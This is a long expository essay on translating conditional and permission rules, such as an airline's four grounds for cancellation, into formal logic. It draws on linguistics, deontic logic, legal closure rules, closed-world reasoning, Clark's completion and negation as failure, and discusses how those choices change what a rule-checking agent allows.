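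Boukendour doesn't discuss permissions as such, but one example, 15% off for anyone who joins before Sunday, closely resembles a company rule. Like the discount, a cancellation policy grants something the company controls. The company decides who may cancel, so customers assume it knows all the grounds for cancelling. They can't discover further grounds by observing the world, as they could with trains and snow, and a printed policy gives them no chance to ask follow-up questions. Von Fintel makes this point about the sign on the bus, whose author can't add anything later, so passengers reasonably expect the full list. An old legal maxim similarly holds that naming one thing excludes others.

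Some people doubt even the bus example, because a healthy young passenger who takes the seat on an empty bus doesn't seem to do anything wrong. Von Fintel answers that she does break the rule but knows nobody will mind. The exclusion is easier to see when the same sign marks a parking space outside a busy supermarket.

There is good reason to expect permissions to invite the inference strongly, and Cariani and Rips suspect they do. But neither they nor Evcen and colleagues tested permissions, so the case rests mostly on theory and examples like these.

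The same inference helps explain why reviewers miss gaps in an encoding. The author of the cancellation rule knows that the list is complete and has probably never met a customer who read it otherwise. Evcen and colleagues cite work suggesting that people perfect conditionals with little measurable effort, perhaps by default. A reviewer comparing the sentence with the formula *w* → *c* could easily read the exclusion into both and approve the encoding.

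### "Unless" and the robot's curtains

Rule-writers often use "unless" for exceptions, which raises the same problem. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) translates rules for robots from ordinary language into logic. Philosophers, lawyers and other experts write these rules. In the paper's running example, a nursing-home robot should open the curtains when a user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

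Taken alone, the first part of the rule says that the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, Troquard and colleagues translate "*A* unless *B*" as "if not *B*, then *A*". This formula requires the robot to open the curtains for a dressed user but leaves open what it does for an undressed one. They hold that "if the user is undressed, the robot does not open the curtains" is only an implicature, and they support this with Grice's cancellation test. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she misses it when she is in Rome, but the speaker can add that she may still attend remotely. The full curtain rule cancels its own suggestion in the same way, because it has the robot open the curtains for an undressed user who is highly distressed.

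The words "in which case" supply the missing half. "*A* unless *B*, in which case *C*" becomes

(¬*B* → *A*) ∧ (*B* → *C*)

so the rule determines what happens whether *B* is true or false. Write *a* for "the user asks", *d* for "the user is dressed" and *h* for "the user is highly distressed". Let *o* and *n* stand for obligations to open the curtains and not to open them, and *s* for the obligation to explain. The whole rule is then

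(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*)

This covers every case in which the user has asked, whether or not the user is dressed or distressed. If nobody asks, the formula neither requires the robot to open the curtains nor forbids it. "When the user asks" is another sufficient condition that a human reader might take as necessary.

On the opposing reading, "*A* unless *B*" means "*A* if and only if not *B*", so the exclusion is part of the word's meaning. Troquard and colleagues call this reading extremely tempting, and some linguists defend versions of it. Their case is strongest with sentences like "Every student will succeed unless he goofs off", which seems to imply that students who goof off will not succeed. In *Unless*, Nadathur and Lassiter (2019) compared "unless" with "if not" in an experiment and found differences, some clear-cut and some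 a matter of degree. These results contradict the earlier accounts. Nadathur and Lassiter explain the pattern partly by implicature and partly by presupposition, meaning what a sentence takes for granted. "If not" is therefore an imperfect paraphrase of "unless", but the results don't show that the exclusion is simply part of the word's meaning.

The choice of reading changes which requests a checker allows. "You may cancel unless more than 24 hours have passed since booking" sounds like a clear ban on late cancellations. Troquard and colleagues' translation turns it into *w* → *c*, the same formula as for "you may cancel if you booked within 24 hours". A checker that tests for consistency would again allow the request at 30 hours under this translation, but would block it under the "if and only if" reading.

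### How requirements engineers read "if"

Software engineers face this choice whenever they turn written requirements into code or tests, and some have settled it by convention. In *Towards Causality Extraction from Requirements*, Fischbach, Hauptmann and colleagues (2020) consider the requirement that the system shall show an error message if it detects an error. They grant that the sentence is literally one-way but argue that its author means "if and only if", and they cite EARS, a writing guideline that defines such sentences that way. If a second requirement calls for an error message after a wrong password, they join the two causes with "or" in a single "if and only if" statement.

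A year later, several members of an overlapping team checked whether practitioners actually read requirements like this. Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, surveyed 104 people who write, check or implement requirements in industry. Each of them read 12 conditional sentences:

- four about an automatic car door, from a Mercedes-Benz document
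- four about aerospace systems, from NASA and ESA documents
- four abstract ones about "event A" and "event B", with the same structure as the car-door sentences

Each group used "if", "when", "while" and "after" once. For every sentence, participants chose what happens if the condition does not occur. They could answer that the result does not occur either (the condition is also necessary), that the statement doesn't define this (the condition is only sufficient), or that the result occurs nevertheless. The last option was a control to catch careless reading.

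Of the 1,248 answers, 46.9% treated the condition as also necessary, 51% treated it as only sufficient, and 2.1% chose the control. Experience had no detectable effect on this question, and the word that introduced the condition wasn't the main reason for the near-even split. For one sentence with "if", 80% agreed that the condition was only sufficient, but opinion on the others was fairly balanced.

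Knowing the subject shifted readers' answers slightly, but they still disagreed. For the car door, which everyone presumably understands, 54.3% of answers treated the condition as necessary and 45% as only sufficient. For the aerospace and abstract sentences, 53.1% and 55% of answers, respectively, treated it as only sufficient. The difference is statistically significant but weak. People who know how a car door should behave are probably more willing to fill in what the sentence leaves out, as are people who know how airlines treat late cancellations.

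The exact percentages may not carry over to other readers. The researchers recruited participants largely through their own contacts, 94.2% of them worked in Germany, and the same share were not native English speakers. The sentences also described how machines behave, whereas a company policy grants permissions, and readers may be more likely to interpret a permission as "only if". Offering "not defined in the statement" as an answer may also have made some people read more literally than they would at work.

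Even so, when answers split this closely, any fixed translation will contradict many readers. Fischbach and colleagues conclude that their results refute the assumption that a stated condition is always necessary, but treating it as only sufficient would have contradicted nearly half the answers. They advise writers always to state the negative case, for instance with an "else" clause. They also want tools that generate tests from conditionals to prompt the people responsible with the question, "Is the negative case of your conditional also valid?"

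## What silence means in law and in the logic of norms

An engineer can usually ask whoever wrote a requirement whether its negative case is valid, but neither a program nor a judge applying an old statute can do that. Lawyers and logicians have therefore long argued about what to conclude when no rule mentions an act, and much of the argument depends on separating two meanings of "permitted".

### Weak and strong permission

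An act is weakly permitted if no rule prohibits it. It is strongly permitted if some rule permits it, either outright or because the permission follows from other rules. Beirlaen and Straßer (2013), in *Two adaptive logics of norm-propositions*, define both as statements about what a set of rules contains. In a slightly simplified notation, O*A* means "some rule makes *A* obligatory" and P*A* means "some rule permits *A*". To prohibit *A* is to make its omission obligatory, so "some rule prohibits *A*" is O¬*A*. This gives three formulas:

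- weak permission: ¬O¬*A*
- strong permission: P*A*
- a gap: ¬P*A* ∧ ¬O¬*A*, so that no rule permits *A* and no rule prohibits it

The traditional scheme, in which an act is permissible whenever its opposite isn't obligatory, has only weak permission, so it leaves no gaps.

If *k* stands for "the customer cancels", the policy's only rule on cancelling gives P*k* for bookings up to 24 hours old. That rule does not apply to the customer who booked 30 hours ago. Since no rule permits or forbids her cancellation, it is weakly permitted but not strongly permitted. The table compares her with three other customers.

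| Case | A rule prohibits cancelling | Weakly permitted | Strongly permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| booked 10 hours ago | no | yes | yes |
| booked 30 hours ago | no | **yes** | **no** |
| booked 30 hours ago, exclusion added to the policy | yes | no | no |
| business class at 30 hours, with a permission for business class and a clashing exclusion | yes | no | yes |

The last two columns match the decisions of the two solver tests. A checker that uses the consistency test allows any action that is weakly permitted, and one that uses the entailment test allows any action that is strongly permitted. The programmer's choice of test determines which kind of permission an agent needs before it acts.

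### What an explicit permission adds

People who write rules often state permissions, such as that customers may cancel within 24 hours. If everything not prohibited is already allowed, this rule seems redundant, because customers could cancel at 10 hours or at 30 hours without it.

Often the permission is an exception to a prohibition. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, take an example from Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which forbids people to engage in credit activities without a licence. They encode this rule as a general prohibition and a permission for licence-holders, and declare the permission stronger.

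They also explain why a duty can't replace a permission. Suppose drivers must not make a U-turn at traffic lights unless a sign allows it. If the encoding represents the sign as a duty to make a U-turn, and that duty overrides the ban, every driver who reaches the sign must make a U-turn. A permission lifts the ban without creating a duty. *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic*, by Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, defines an obligation with exceptions accordingly: an act is obligatory if the duty-imposing rules require it and no strong permission allows the contrary.

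A permission can also restrict people who make rules later. Governatori and colleagues point out that a strong permission makes sense even when nobody has yet prohibited the act, because it can prevent future prohibitions from taking effect. A constitutional right to publish restricts a legislature in this way. An airline's head office could similarly use a permission to prevent an airport manager from banning all cancellations on a busy weekend. The customer at 30 hours has no such protection, since the manager could ban her cancellation without contradicting any existing rule.

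The cancellation list seems to do neither of these things. It contains no general ban to which the four grounds could be exceptions, and nothing suggests that the airline was worried about its own managers. But an airline that let everyone cancel at any time would have no reason to publish four grounds. A reader who assumes that the list has a purpose will therefore conclude that the grounds are exceptions to an unwritten ban on cancelling. A reader who relies on conditional perfection reaches the same conclusion by asking why the list stops where it does, rather than why anyone wrote a list at all.

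### Learning a default from two rules

If readers reason this way, the kind of rule they see should affect what they assume about whatever the rules don't mention. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Gerald Gaus tested this with two opposite defaults. The natural liberty principle permits whatever no rule prohibits, and the residual prohibition principle prohibits whatever no rule permits.

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found that people infer either default, depending on which rules they have learned. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated one of the experiments with 80 adults. Participants read about mice on a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn. The mice's rule book had only two rules. For half the participants, the rules allowed mice to visit the red barn and the yellow barn. For the other half, the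 rules prohibited both visits. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how far it was permissible, forbidden and obligatory for a mouse to visit the green barn. Another 40 adults did the same after reading that mice must visit the red and yellow barns.

| Rules learned | Green barn permissible | Green barn forbidden | Green barn obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| two permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| two prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
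| two obligations | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

Neither rule book mentioned the green barn, yet the difference between permissions and prohibitions was very large for a six-point scale. Obligations had a less clear effect. Adults tended to deny that the visit was forbidden, but their average rating for "permissible" wasn't significantly above the midpoint of 3.5. Stegall and colleagues also tested 103 children aged four to six, who drew the opposite conclusion from obligations. The researchers were still collecting data from children at the time.

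Earlier results were less symmetrical. *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols 2017) reports two experiments, with 114 and 49 people, in which only those who had learned prohibitions answered significantly differently from chance. In another experiment, with 93 people, the permission and prohibition groups differed sharply. A third group, which learned one rule of each kind, leaned towards natural liberty, and its answers were only just significantly different from the prohibition group's. Nichols and Gaus found the same lean in their 2018 experiments, and also found that people were less inclined to infer natural liberty if the act could do harm.

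The proposed explanation is that learners assume their teacher knows the rules and chooses helpful examples. If mice could go anywhere by default, a helpful teacher would have no reason to mention that they may visit the red barn. Some of Gaus and Nichols's participants explained their answers this way, writing that they would have expected a rule if the green barn were off limits.

The inference is easier in the farm scenario than with a company's policy. Participants know that the book has only two rules, and both concern the same kind of act. The airline's policy has both permissions and prohibitions, mostly divided by topic, so a reader could apply residual prohibition to cancellations and natural liberty to name corrections.

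### Where the law uses each default

Lawyers use both natural liberty and residual prohibition as closure rules. Criminal law uses natural liberty, which it calls *nullum crimen sine lege* ("no crime without a law"). A court can't convict someone of an act that no law had made criminal, however harmful the act. Some authorities extend the principle beyond criminal law. *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure* (Navarro, 2024) gives the example of Article 19 of Argentina's constitution, which explicitly permits everything that the law doesn't expressly prohibit.

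When the law is silent, public bodies often may not act. In *R v Somerset County Council, ex parte Fewings* (1994), an English judge, John Laws, considered a county council's ban on stag hunting on land it owned. Laws held that private people may do anything the law doesn't prohibit, but that a public body needs legal authority for whatever it does. A private landowner could have banned hunting out of moral disapproval, but the council could use only the powers Parliament had given it for managing land, and Laws decided that these did not cover a ban on moral grounds. The Court of Appeal upheld the result on narrower reasoning.

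An airline's agent is somewhat like the council, because it acts on delegated authority and changes records that belong to someone else. That is a reason to require strong permission for cancellations. It is a weaker reason to require it for harmless acts, such as answering a question about baggage, which the policy's author is unlikely to think to authorise one by one.

Legal tradition does not fully determine whether a system favours natural liberty or residual prohibition. Verenich, in *The Gaps in Legal Systems*, reports a broader generalisation that common-law countries such as England favour natural liberty and continental European systems favour residual prohibition. But Argentina's law belongs to the continental tradition, and its constitution contains one of the clearest statements of natural liberty. In the Somerset case, an English court applied both defaults in a single judgment,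 to different kinds of people.

In private disputes neither default works well. If a factory's smoke ruins a neighbour's washing and no rule mentions smoke, the factory wins under natural liberty. But the neighbour could also argue that no rule obliges her to put up with the smoke. Navarro quotes the legal philosopher Arend Soeteman, who argues that in civil law one party's right always implies the other's wrong, so a judge has no reason to refuse compensation every time a harm was not specifically forbidden in advance.

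### Why logic can't supply the default

Some legal theorists have held that natural liberty is logically true of every legal system, and that the law therefore never has gaps. The Argentine philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin attacked this view in *Normative Systems* (1971) by asking which kind of permission the principle refers to. Verenich and Navarro both draw on their argument.

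Suppose "permitted" means weakly permitted. Then "what is not prohibited is permitted" becomes

¬O¬*A* → ¬O¬*A*

This is certainly true but can't decide a case, because it means only that no rule prohibits what no rule prohibits. Applied to the customer at 30 hours, it just restates the known fact that the airline has no rule against her cancellation.

Now suppose "permitted" means strongly permitted. The principle becomes

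¬O¬*A* → P*A*

This version is false exactly when no rule prohibits *A* and no rule permits it, which is the definition of a gap. Anyone who asserts it is therefore claiming that the system has no gaps, and would have to check the rules to verify that. It fails for the airline, where no rule permits cancelling at 30 hours. An authority can make it true by enacting it, as Argentina did. Beirlaen and Straßer use this formula to express *nullum crimen* but leave it out of their logic because it would rule out gaps in advance. They quote Bulygin's conclusion that completeness is "an empirical, contingent, question", whose answer depends on what the system contains.

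The same argument works equally well against residual prohibition. Verenich mentions that theorists also distinguish weak from strong prohibition, where an act is weakly prohibited if no rule permits it. If "prohibited" has this weak sense, "what is not permitted is prohibited" is trivial too. The customer's cancellation at 30 hours is then both weakly permitted and weakly prohibited, without contradiction, because each phrase means only that a rule is missing. Silence alone therefore favors neither the airline nor the customer.

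The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended the view that the law's silence leaves no gap. He argued that the law either gives someone a conclusive reason to do something or it doesn't, and if it doesn't, the person is free not to do it. Raz thought closure rules follow from the meaning of "permitted" and "prohibited", so no legislature has to enact them. The practical argument for his view is more persuasive. Courts have to decide the cases before them, and Raz held that if one party claims a right to a service from the other and no law grants that right, the claimant doesn't have it and should lose.

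Navarro accepts that such a court would reach a decision but denies that logic requires it to. A truth about the meaning of "permitted" can't turn an unregulated act into a regulated one. If judges have a duty to dismiss every claim that no rule supports, some law or established practice must impose that duty. Criminal law has such a rule, but other branches generally don't.

No rule covers the airline's customer, so she loses if she has to show a rule that lets her cancel, and the airline loses if it has to show one that lets it refuse. Raz's approach settles her case only after someone has decided which side needs a rule, and that decision amounts to the closure rule. On this point Alchourrón, Bulygin and Navarro have the better argument, at least for anyone who writes encodings, because the default has to come from the policy's author or from whoever builds the checker.

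Choosing a default doesn't guarantee sensible results either. Lawyers distinguish a normative gap, where no rule settles the case, from what Verenich calls an axiological gap, where a rule settles it but leaves out an exception it ought to contain. Suppose an airline postpones a flight by two days without formally cancelling it. Under a closed list of four grounds, a customer who booked in economy a month ago and has no insurance can't cancel. The closure rule removes the normative gap, but many people would still think the list should cover her case.

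### When duties conflict

Governatori (2024) shows in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* that several standard methods of automated reasoning fail to derive weak permission when two duties conflict, although it seems the easier kind of permission to compute because a program only has to fail to find a prohibition.

The example comes from a real dispute in 2019, when the rescue ship Sea Watch 3 was operating in the Mediterranean. Maritime law requires ships there to help any nearby vessel in distress, but an Italian decree banned Sea Watch 3 from rescuing migrants in a zone off the Italian coast. Suppose a migrant boat gets into trouble in that zone, and neither norm clearly overrides the other. A further norm requires any ship that is permitted not to assist to alert the authorities and keep clear. Does Sea Watch 3 have to leave?

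If a failure to establish the duty to assist makes not assisting weakly permitted, the ship has to leave. But the standard methods don't reach that conclusion:

- The sceptical version of stable semantics works out each way of resolving the conflict and accepts only what holds in all of them. If the duty to assist wins, not assisting isn't weakly permitted. If the ban wins, assisting isn't weakly permitted. Neither permission holds under both outcomes.
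- Well-founded and grounded semantics leave both duties undecided. For these methods, an undecided duty hasn't been ruled out, so no permission follows from it.

In both cases the program doesn't establish either of the duties or either of the weak permissions. This violates the definition of weak permission, which says that an act is weakly permitted whenever the program can't establish a prohibition.

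Governatori and Rotolo (2025), in *Deontic Argumentation*, propose a method that restores it. The method builds a list of accepted arguments and a list of rejected ones. In the first round, the arguments for assisting and for the ban attack each other strongly enough that the method rejects both. These were the only arguments against the two weak permissions, so the method accepts both permissions in the next round. Governatori and Rotolo prove that the method always gives exactly one outcome and never both accepts and rejects the same argument.

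Formal methods can handle weak permission, but what counts as permitted depends on the method. A developer who treats "no prohibition found" as permission could get different behaviour from two reasoning programs given the same rules.

An Italian tribunal later decided that maritime law prevailed in the Sea Watch 3 case, although scholars continued to debate it. Under that ruling, the ship had a duty to assist and the question of weak permission no longer arose.

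### How courts read lists

Courts often have to decide whether a particular list is complete, but they rarely announce a default for everything the law leaves out. For such lists, lawyers have the maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, "to express one thing is to exclude the other". Two United States Supreme Court decisions show its scope.

In *Leatherman v. Tarrant County* (1993), the Supreme Court applied the maxim to the federal rules of procedure, which require extra detail for allegations of fraud or mistake but don't mention suits against local authorities. A lower court had required unusually detailed allegations from people who sued a local authority for violating their civil rights. The Supreme Court concluded that the list excluded such suits, so the lower court couldn't add them. The maxim suited this case because the rules also contain a general standard, which requires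 only a short and plain statement of the claim and applied to anything missing from the list.

In *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to infer an exclusion from silence. Chevron had declined to employ Mario Echazabal at a refinery because chemicals there could worsen his liver disease. Under disability discrimination law, an employer's standards "may include" a requirement that a worker not endanger others in the workplace. Echazabal argued that by mentioning danger to others, Congress had excluded danger to the worker himself. The Court disagreed, partly because "may include" suggests an example rather than a complete list. It also reasoned that if the provision were exhaustive, an employer could not consider danger to people outside the workplace, which Congress could hardly have intended.

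*Expressio unius* is therefore a presumption about what the drafters of a list meant, and evidence can defeat it. The airline's list looks more like the one in *Leatherman*. It has no word like "include", and the policy's warning to check the rules before cancelling also suggests that the list is complete. But the policy lacks the general standard that made *Leatherman* an easy case.

The legal scholar Layman Allen thought drafters should leave less of this work to the courts. In *Symbolic Logic: A Razor-Edged Tool for Drafting and Interpreting Legal Documents* (*Yale Law Journal*, 1957), he proposed breaking legal provisions into their simplest statements and joining them with a few precisely defined connectives. Two of these were implication, the one-way "if", and coimplication, which means "if and only if". Ordinary legal prose uses "if" for both, often without the drafter noticing the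 ambiguity.

Rewriting the cancellation rule in Allen's style would force its author to choose between the two readings, so no court or checker would have to guess whether the list is complete. The method helps less with a rule already in force, because it can set out both readings but can't show which one the legislature meant.

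## Completing a set of rules automatically

Allen wanted drafters to choose between "if" and "if and only if" each time they wrote a provision. Two decades later, computer scientists working on databases, where exclusions also go unstated but in a simpler form, found ways to make that choice once for a whole set of rules and have a program add the missing "only if" parts.

### Treating a table as complete

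An airline's database lists its flights and the cities they connect. Someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse will conclude that the flight doesn't connect them, although no entry rules it out. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) uses this example to introduce the closed-world assumption, under which any basic fact that doesn't follow from the database is false. Under the open-world assumption, which ordinary logic and solvers like Z3 use, a missing fact is unknown.

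Reiter illustrates the difference with a school that has four teachers (*a* to *d*) and three students (*A* to *C*). A table records that *a* teaches *A* and *B*, *b* teaches *B*, and *c* teaches *C*. If asked who doesn't teach *B*, most people would answer *c* and *d*. Ordinary logic returns nobody, because the table doesn't rule out that *c* or *d* teaches *B*. To get the human answer from ordinary logic, someone would have to add eight facts, each stating that a particular teacher doesn't teach a particular student. Negative facts outnumber positive ones even in this small school, and a real database could have far too many to write down.

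Reiter's closed-world assumption adds ¬*F* for every basic fact *F* that the database doesn't imply. For the customer with the three-week-old economy booking, the airline's four one-way rules don't imply *c*, so the assumption adds ¬*c*. A checker then refuses her, as it would under the entailment test, but other rules can now use ¬*c* too. If the policy lets agents offer a free date change to anyone who isn't allowed to cancel, the program can derive that she qualifies.

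The closed-world assumption can also make consistent information contradictory. Suppose a customer bought a package with either a business-class seat or full insurance, and the agent knows only *b* ∨ *i*. By ordinary logic she may cancel, since either one permits it. But the database implies neither *b* nor *i*, so the assumption adds both ¬*b* and ¬*i*, which together contradict *b* ∨ *i*. Reiter proves that this can't happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which are rules that never conclude "this or that". The airline's four permissions are all Horn clauses.

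Reiter also proved that purely negative rules have no effect on closed-world answers in a consistent Horn database. Suppose the airline adds a rule that nobody who has flown part of the trip may cancel. An economy customer without a ground for cancelling already couldn't cancel, so the rule changes nothing for her. But it contradicts an existing permission for a business-class customer who has flown part of the trip, so the database is no longer consistent and the theorem doesn't apply. An encoder therefore can't handle exceptions under the closed-world assumption just by adding them as prohibitions.

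### Clark's completion

Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, closes the rules themselves. The method, now known as Clark's completion, has four steps:

1. Write every rule in the form "condition → conclusion".
2. Collect all the rules with the same conclusion.
3. Join their conditions with "or".
4. Replace "if" with "if and only if".

For the airline, *w* → *c*, *a* → *c*, *b* → *c* and *i* → *c* become

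*c* ↔ (*w* ∨ *a* ∨ *b* ∨ *i*)

*Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, explains that completing a set of rules makes a conclusion false if no rule supports it. Completing a set of permissions therefore prohibits name corrections if nobody wrote a rule permitting them.

The encoder must collect the rules before closing them. The four grounds give 16 combinations, and the airline intends to allow cancellation in 15. The table shows how many combinations each test accepts under three encodings.

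| Encoding | Consistency test accepts | Entailment test accepts | Combinations that produce a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| four one-way rules | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| four rules, each with its own converse | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| one completed rule | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Giving each rule its own converse produces *c* ↔ *w*, *c* ↔ *a*, *c* ↔ *b* and *c* ↔ *i*. Together these force all four grounds to have the same truth value, even though a customer's cabin has nothing to do with whether the airline cancelled the flight. For a business-class customer with no other ground, one formula makes *c* true and the other three make it false. The consistency test accepts only a customer who has all four grounds. The entailment test accepts the intended 15 cases, but accepts 14 of them only because contradictory premises imply everything. If the checker first confirmed that the rules and facts were consistent, it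 would reject all 14.

An encoder who works through a policy sentence by sentence could easily make this mistake, because each permission suggests "only" when read alone. The exclusion comes from the list as a whole, so the encoder can add it only once the list is finished. The same problem arises when the policy changes. If the airline adds a fifth ground and someone adds a one-way rule for it, the old completed formula still excludes customers who have only the new ground. It is safer to store the one-way rules and regenerate the completed formula after every change.

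When rules name individuals, completing them also requires statements about which names refer to different things, and Clark's completed database includes these. Suppose a table lists Ada and Ben as insured. Its completion makes a customer insured if and only if the customer is Ada or Ben. To derive that Cleo is uninsured, a program also needs statements that Cleo is neither of them. But if the booking system lists Ben as "Benjamin", the same kind of statement makes the program treat Benjamin as a third person and wrongly derive that he is uninsured.

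### Negation as failure

Prolog, a programming language based on logic, can get the effect of completion without building the completed formula. To check whether the customer with the three-week-old booking may cancel, a Prolog program tries the rules for *c* one at a time. She didn't book within the last 24 hours, the airline hasn't cancelled the flight, she isn't in business class and she has no insurance. Every attempt to prove *c* fails, so the program treats *c* as false, which means she may not cancel.

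Clark called this step negation as failure and showed that every negative conclusion it yields follows from the completed rules. Jaffar and colleagues (1983) proved the converse for Horn rules in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*. If the completed rules imply that a basic fact is false, the search for a proof of it will fail.

The three methods can give different results when rules are circular. Suppose a passenger has priority status if a travelling companion has it, and that Ann and Bob are travelling together and neither qualifies in any other way. Under Reiter's assumption neither has priority, because the rules don't imply that either does. Completion yields only that Ann has priority if and only if Bob does. A solver can satisfy that condition by giving both of them priority, so a checker that uses the consistency test would grant it to both. A Prolog program may never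 answer, because checking Ann requires checking Bob, which requires checking Ann again.

Other circular rules leave a choice open. If an agent may cancel when it may not rebook, and may rebook when it may not cancel, completion implies that exactly one of the two actions is allowed but doesn't determine which. According to *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, these problems don't arise if no conclusion depends on itself, even indirectly. The completion is then always consistent and gives every statement exactly one truth value.

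That guarantee applies to facts as well as permissions. If nobody has supplied a fact, no rule supports it, so full completion makes it false.

### How a missing record becomes a refusal

The closed-world assumption treats anything not known to be true as if it were known to be false. Reiter warns that the method "presumes total knowledge" of the subject. If nobody at the school knew whether *a* taught *C*, leaving that pair out of the table would wrongly imply that *a* didn't.

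An encoder can avoid some of this by completing the rule for *c* while leaving the facts open. The table compares the two approaches for an economy customer whose only possible ground is insurance.

| Insurance record | Rule completed, facts left open | Rule completed, missing facts treated as false |
|---|---|---|
| covers her reason | allowed | allowed |
| doesn't cover her reason | not allowed | not allowed |
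| missing | undetermined | **not allowed** |

Treating missing facts as false stops a consistency test from allowing a cancellation just because the language model failed to extract a fact. But it also means refusing a customer with valid insurance whose record was lost, and the program will wrongly report that she has no cover when it has only failed to find any. If missing facts are left undetermined, the checker can run both solver queries, find that the answer depends on *i*, and have the agent ask her about her insurance.

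The assumption is safer when whoever keeps the record would have noted the fact if it were true. *Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives the example of a resort whose description doesn't mention a beach. A resort next to a beach would almost certainly advertise it, so a reader can reasonably conclude that this one isn't next to a beach. An airline has good reason to record every flight it cancels, so a missing cancellation record is strong evidence that the flight is running. But the airline may know much less about insurance a customer bought elsewhere. An encoder could therefore sensibly treat a missing entry as false for *a* and as unknown for *i*.

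### Why a new rule can withdraw an old conclusion

With completion, adding a rule can remove a conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic adding a premise never does. For example, the airline postponed the economy customer's flight by two days without cancelling it. Under the four grounds, the program concludes that she may not cancel. If the airline then adds long delays as a fifth ground, the same program concludes that she may. The earlier conclusion relied on the assumption that the four grounds were the only ones, and that assumption no longer holds.

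Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic. The standard example, which Gao (2019) retells in *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning*, is about a bird named Tweety. Birds typically fly, so it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety flies, and then to withdraw that conclusion after learning that Tweety is a penguin.

A system that stores its refusals therefore has to recompute them whenever the rules change. Reviewers can check *w* → *c* against the sentence it came from, because its meaning doesn't depend on the rest of the policy. But to check that a particular customer may *not* cancel, they have to read every rule that could permit it, including rules that other people maintain.

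### The British Nationality Act program

Legislation is full of lists, exceptions and scattered definitions, which makes it a hard test for these methods. In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules, without expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), who describe the work in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, estimated that the complete act would take about 500 rules. By December 1983, around 150 rules, covering how people acquire citizenship, were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The team suggested that companies could use the same techniques for their own policies, such as an airline's rules for refunding tickets and changing reservations.

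The act's opening provision makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent was a citizen or had settled there. The program represents this with "if" rules and works backwards from the question. To determine whether Peter is a citizen, it looks for a rule that would make him one, then asks the user when and where he was born and who his father is. Because it asks for missing facts, it doesn't have to treat every missing fact as false. Some conditions, such as being "of good character", are too vague to look up. The program assumes these conditions hold and includes them in its answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

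Negation as failure worked well for exceptions. When the act took effect, it gave British citizenship to people who held the older status of citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies and had the right to live in the United Kingdom. A separate subsection excluded some of them. Sergot and colleagues wrote the exclusions as rules for a new conclusion, "is prevented from acquiring citizenship", and added the condition "not prevented" to the main rule. If the program can't show that an exclusion applies to someone, it assumes that none does. The main rule stays close to the act's wording, and a new exclusion needs only one more rule.

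The method failed on a provision about abandoned babies. Under the act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The natural translation contains two negations: the baby is a citizen if the program can't show that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent. Suppose a programmer implements both negations as failure to find a proof. For a baby whose parents are unknown, the program would reason like this:

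1. It can't show that either parent qualifies.
2. It therefore concludes that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent.
3. The contrary has now apparently been shown, so the baby isn't a citizen.

This is the opposite of what the act intends. The inner "not" has to mean that someone has established that the fact is false. Sergot and colleagues therefore gave "not born to a qualifying parent" its own definition, which requires the program to identify both parents and establish that neither qualified. Ideally, further rules would have defined when a parent is not a citizen, but the act allowed too many possibilities for that to be practical, so the program asks the user.

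The program may also have to withdraw a conclusion it reached under this provision. If the baby's parents turn up and neither was a citizen or settled in the country, the program's answer changes from "citizen" to "not a citizen". Sergot and colleagues found nothing in the act that dealt with this possibility, and suspected that its drafters hadn't thought of it.

Treating the whole act as complete would be unsafe if people could also become citizens in some way it didn't mention. Robert Kowalski, a member of the team, addressed this three years later in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989). He points to section 37(4), under which nobody can become a Commonwealth citizen or British subject "otherwise than under this Act". So many clauses define these statuses that writing each definition as "if and only if" would be impractical. The drafters instead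 used one sentence to rule out any other way of acquiring them. The airline could do the same by adding "no other cancellations are permitted" after its four grounds.

Kowalski objects to negation as failure mainly because it supplies the "only if" half of every definition, even where the rule writer didn't intend it. He proposes that the rule writer explicitly declare when all the rules for a conclusion have been given, and that programs use negation as failure only for those conclusions.

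### Where completion refuses too much

Without such a declaration, completion turns every list into an exhaustive one. Some lists only give examples, like the "may include" provision in *Chevron v. Echazabal*. A program that completed that provision would have ruled out every danger except the one it mentioned. If an insurance guide says that covered reasons "include illness and severe weather", completing the list denies cover to a customer called for jury service. An encoder who reduces the sentence to "illness → covered" and "severe weather → covered" has already removed "include", the only word that showed the list was open.

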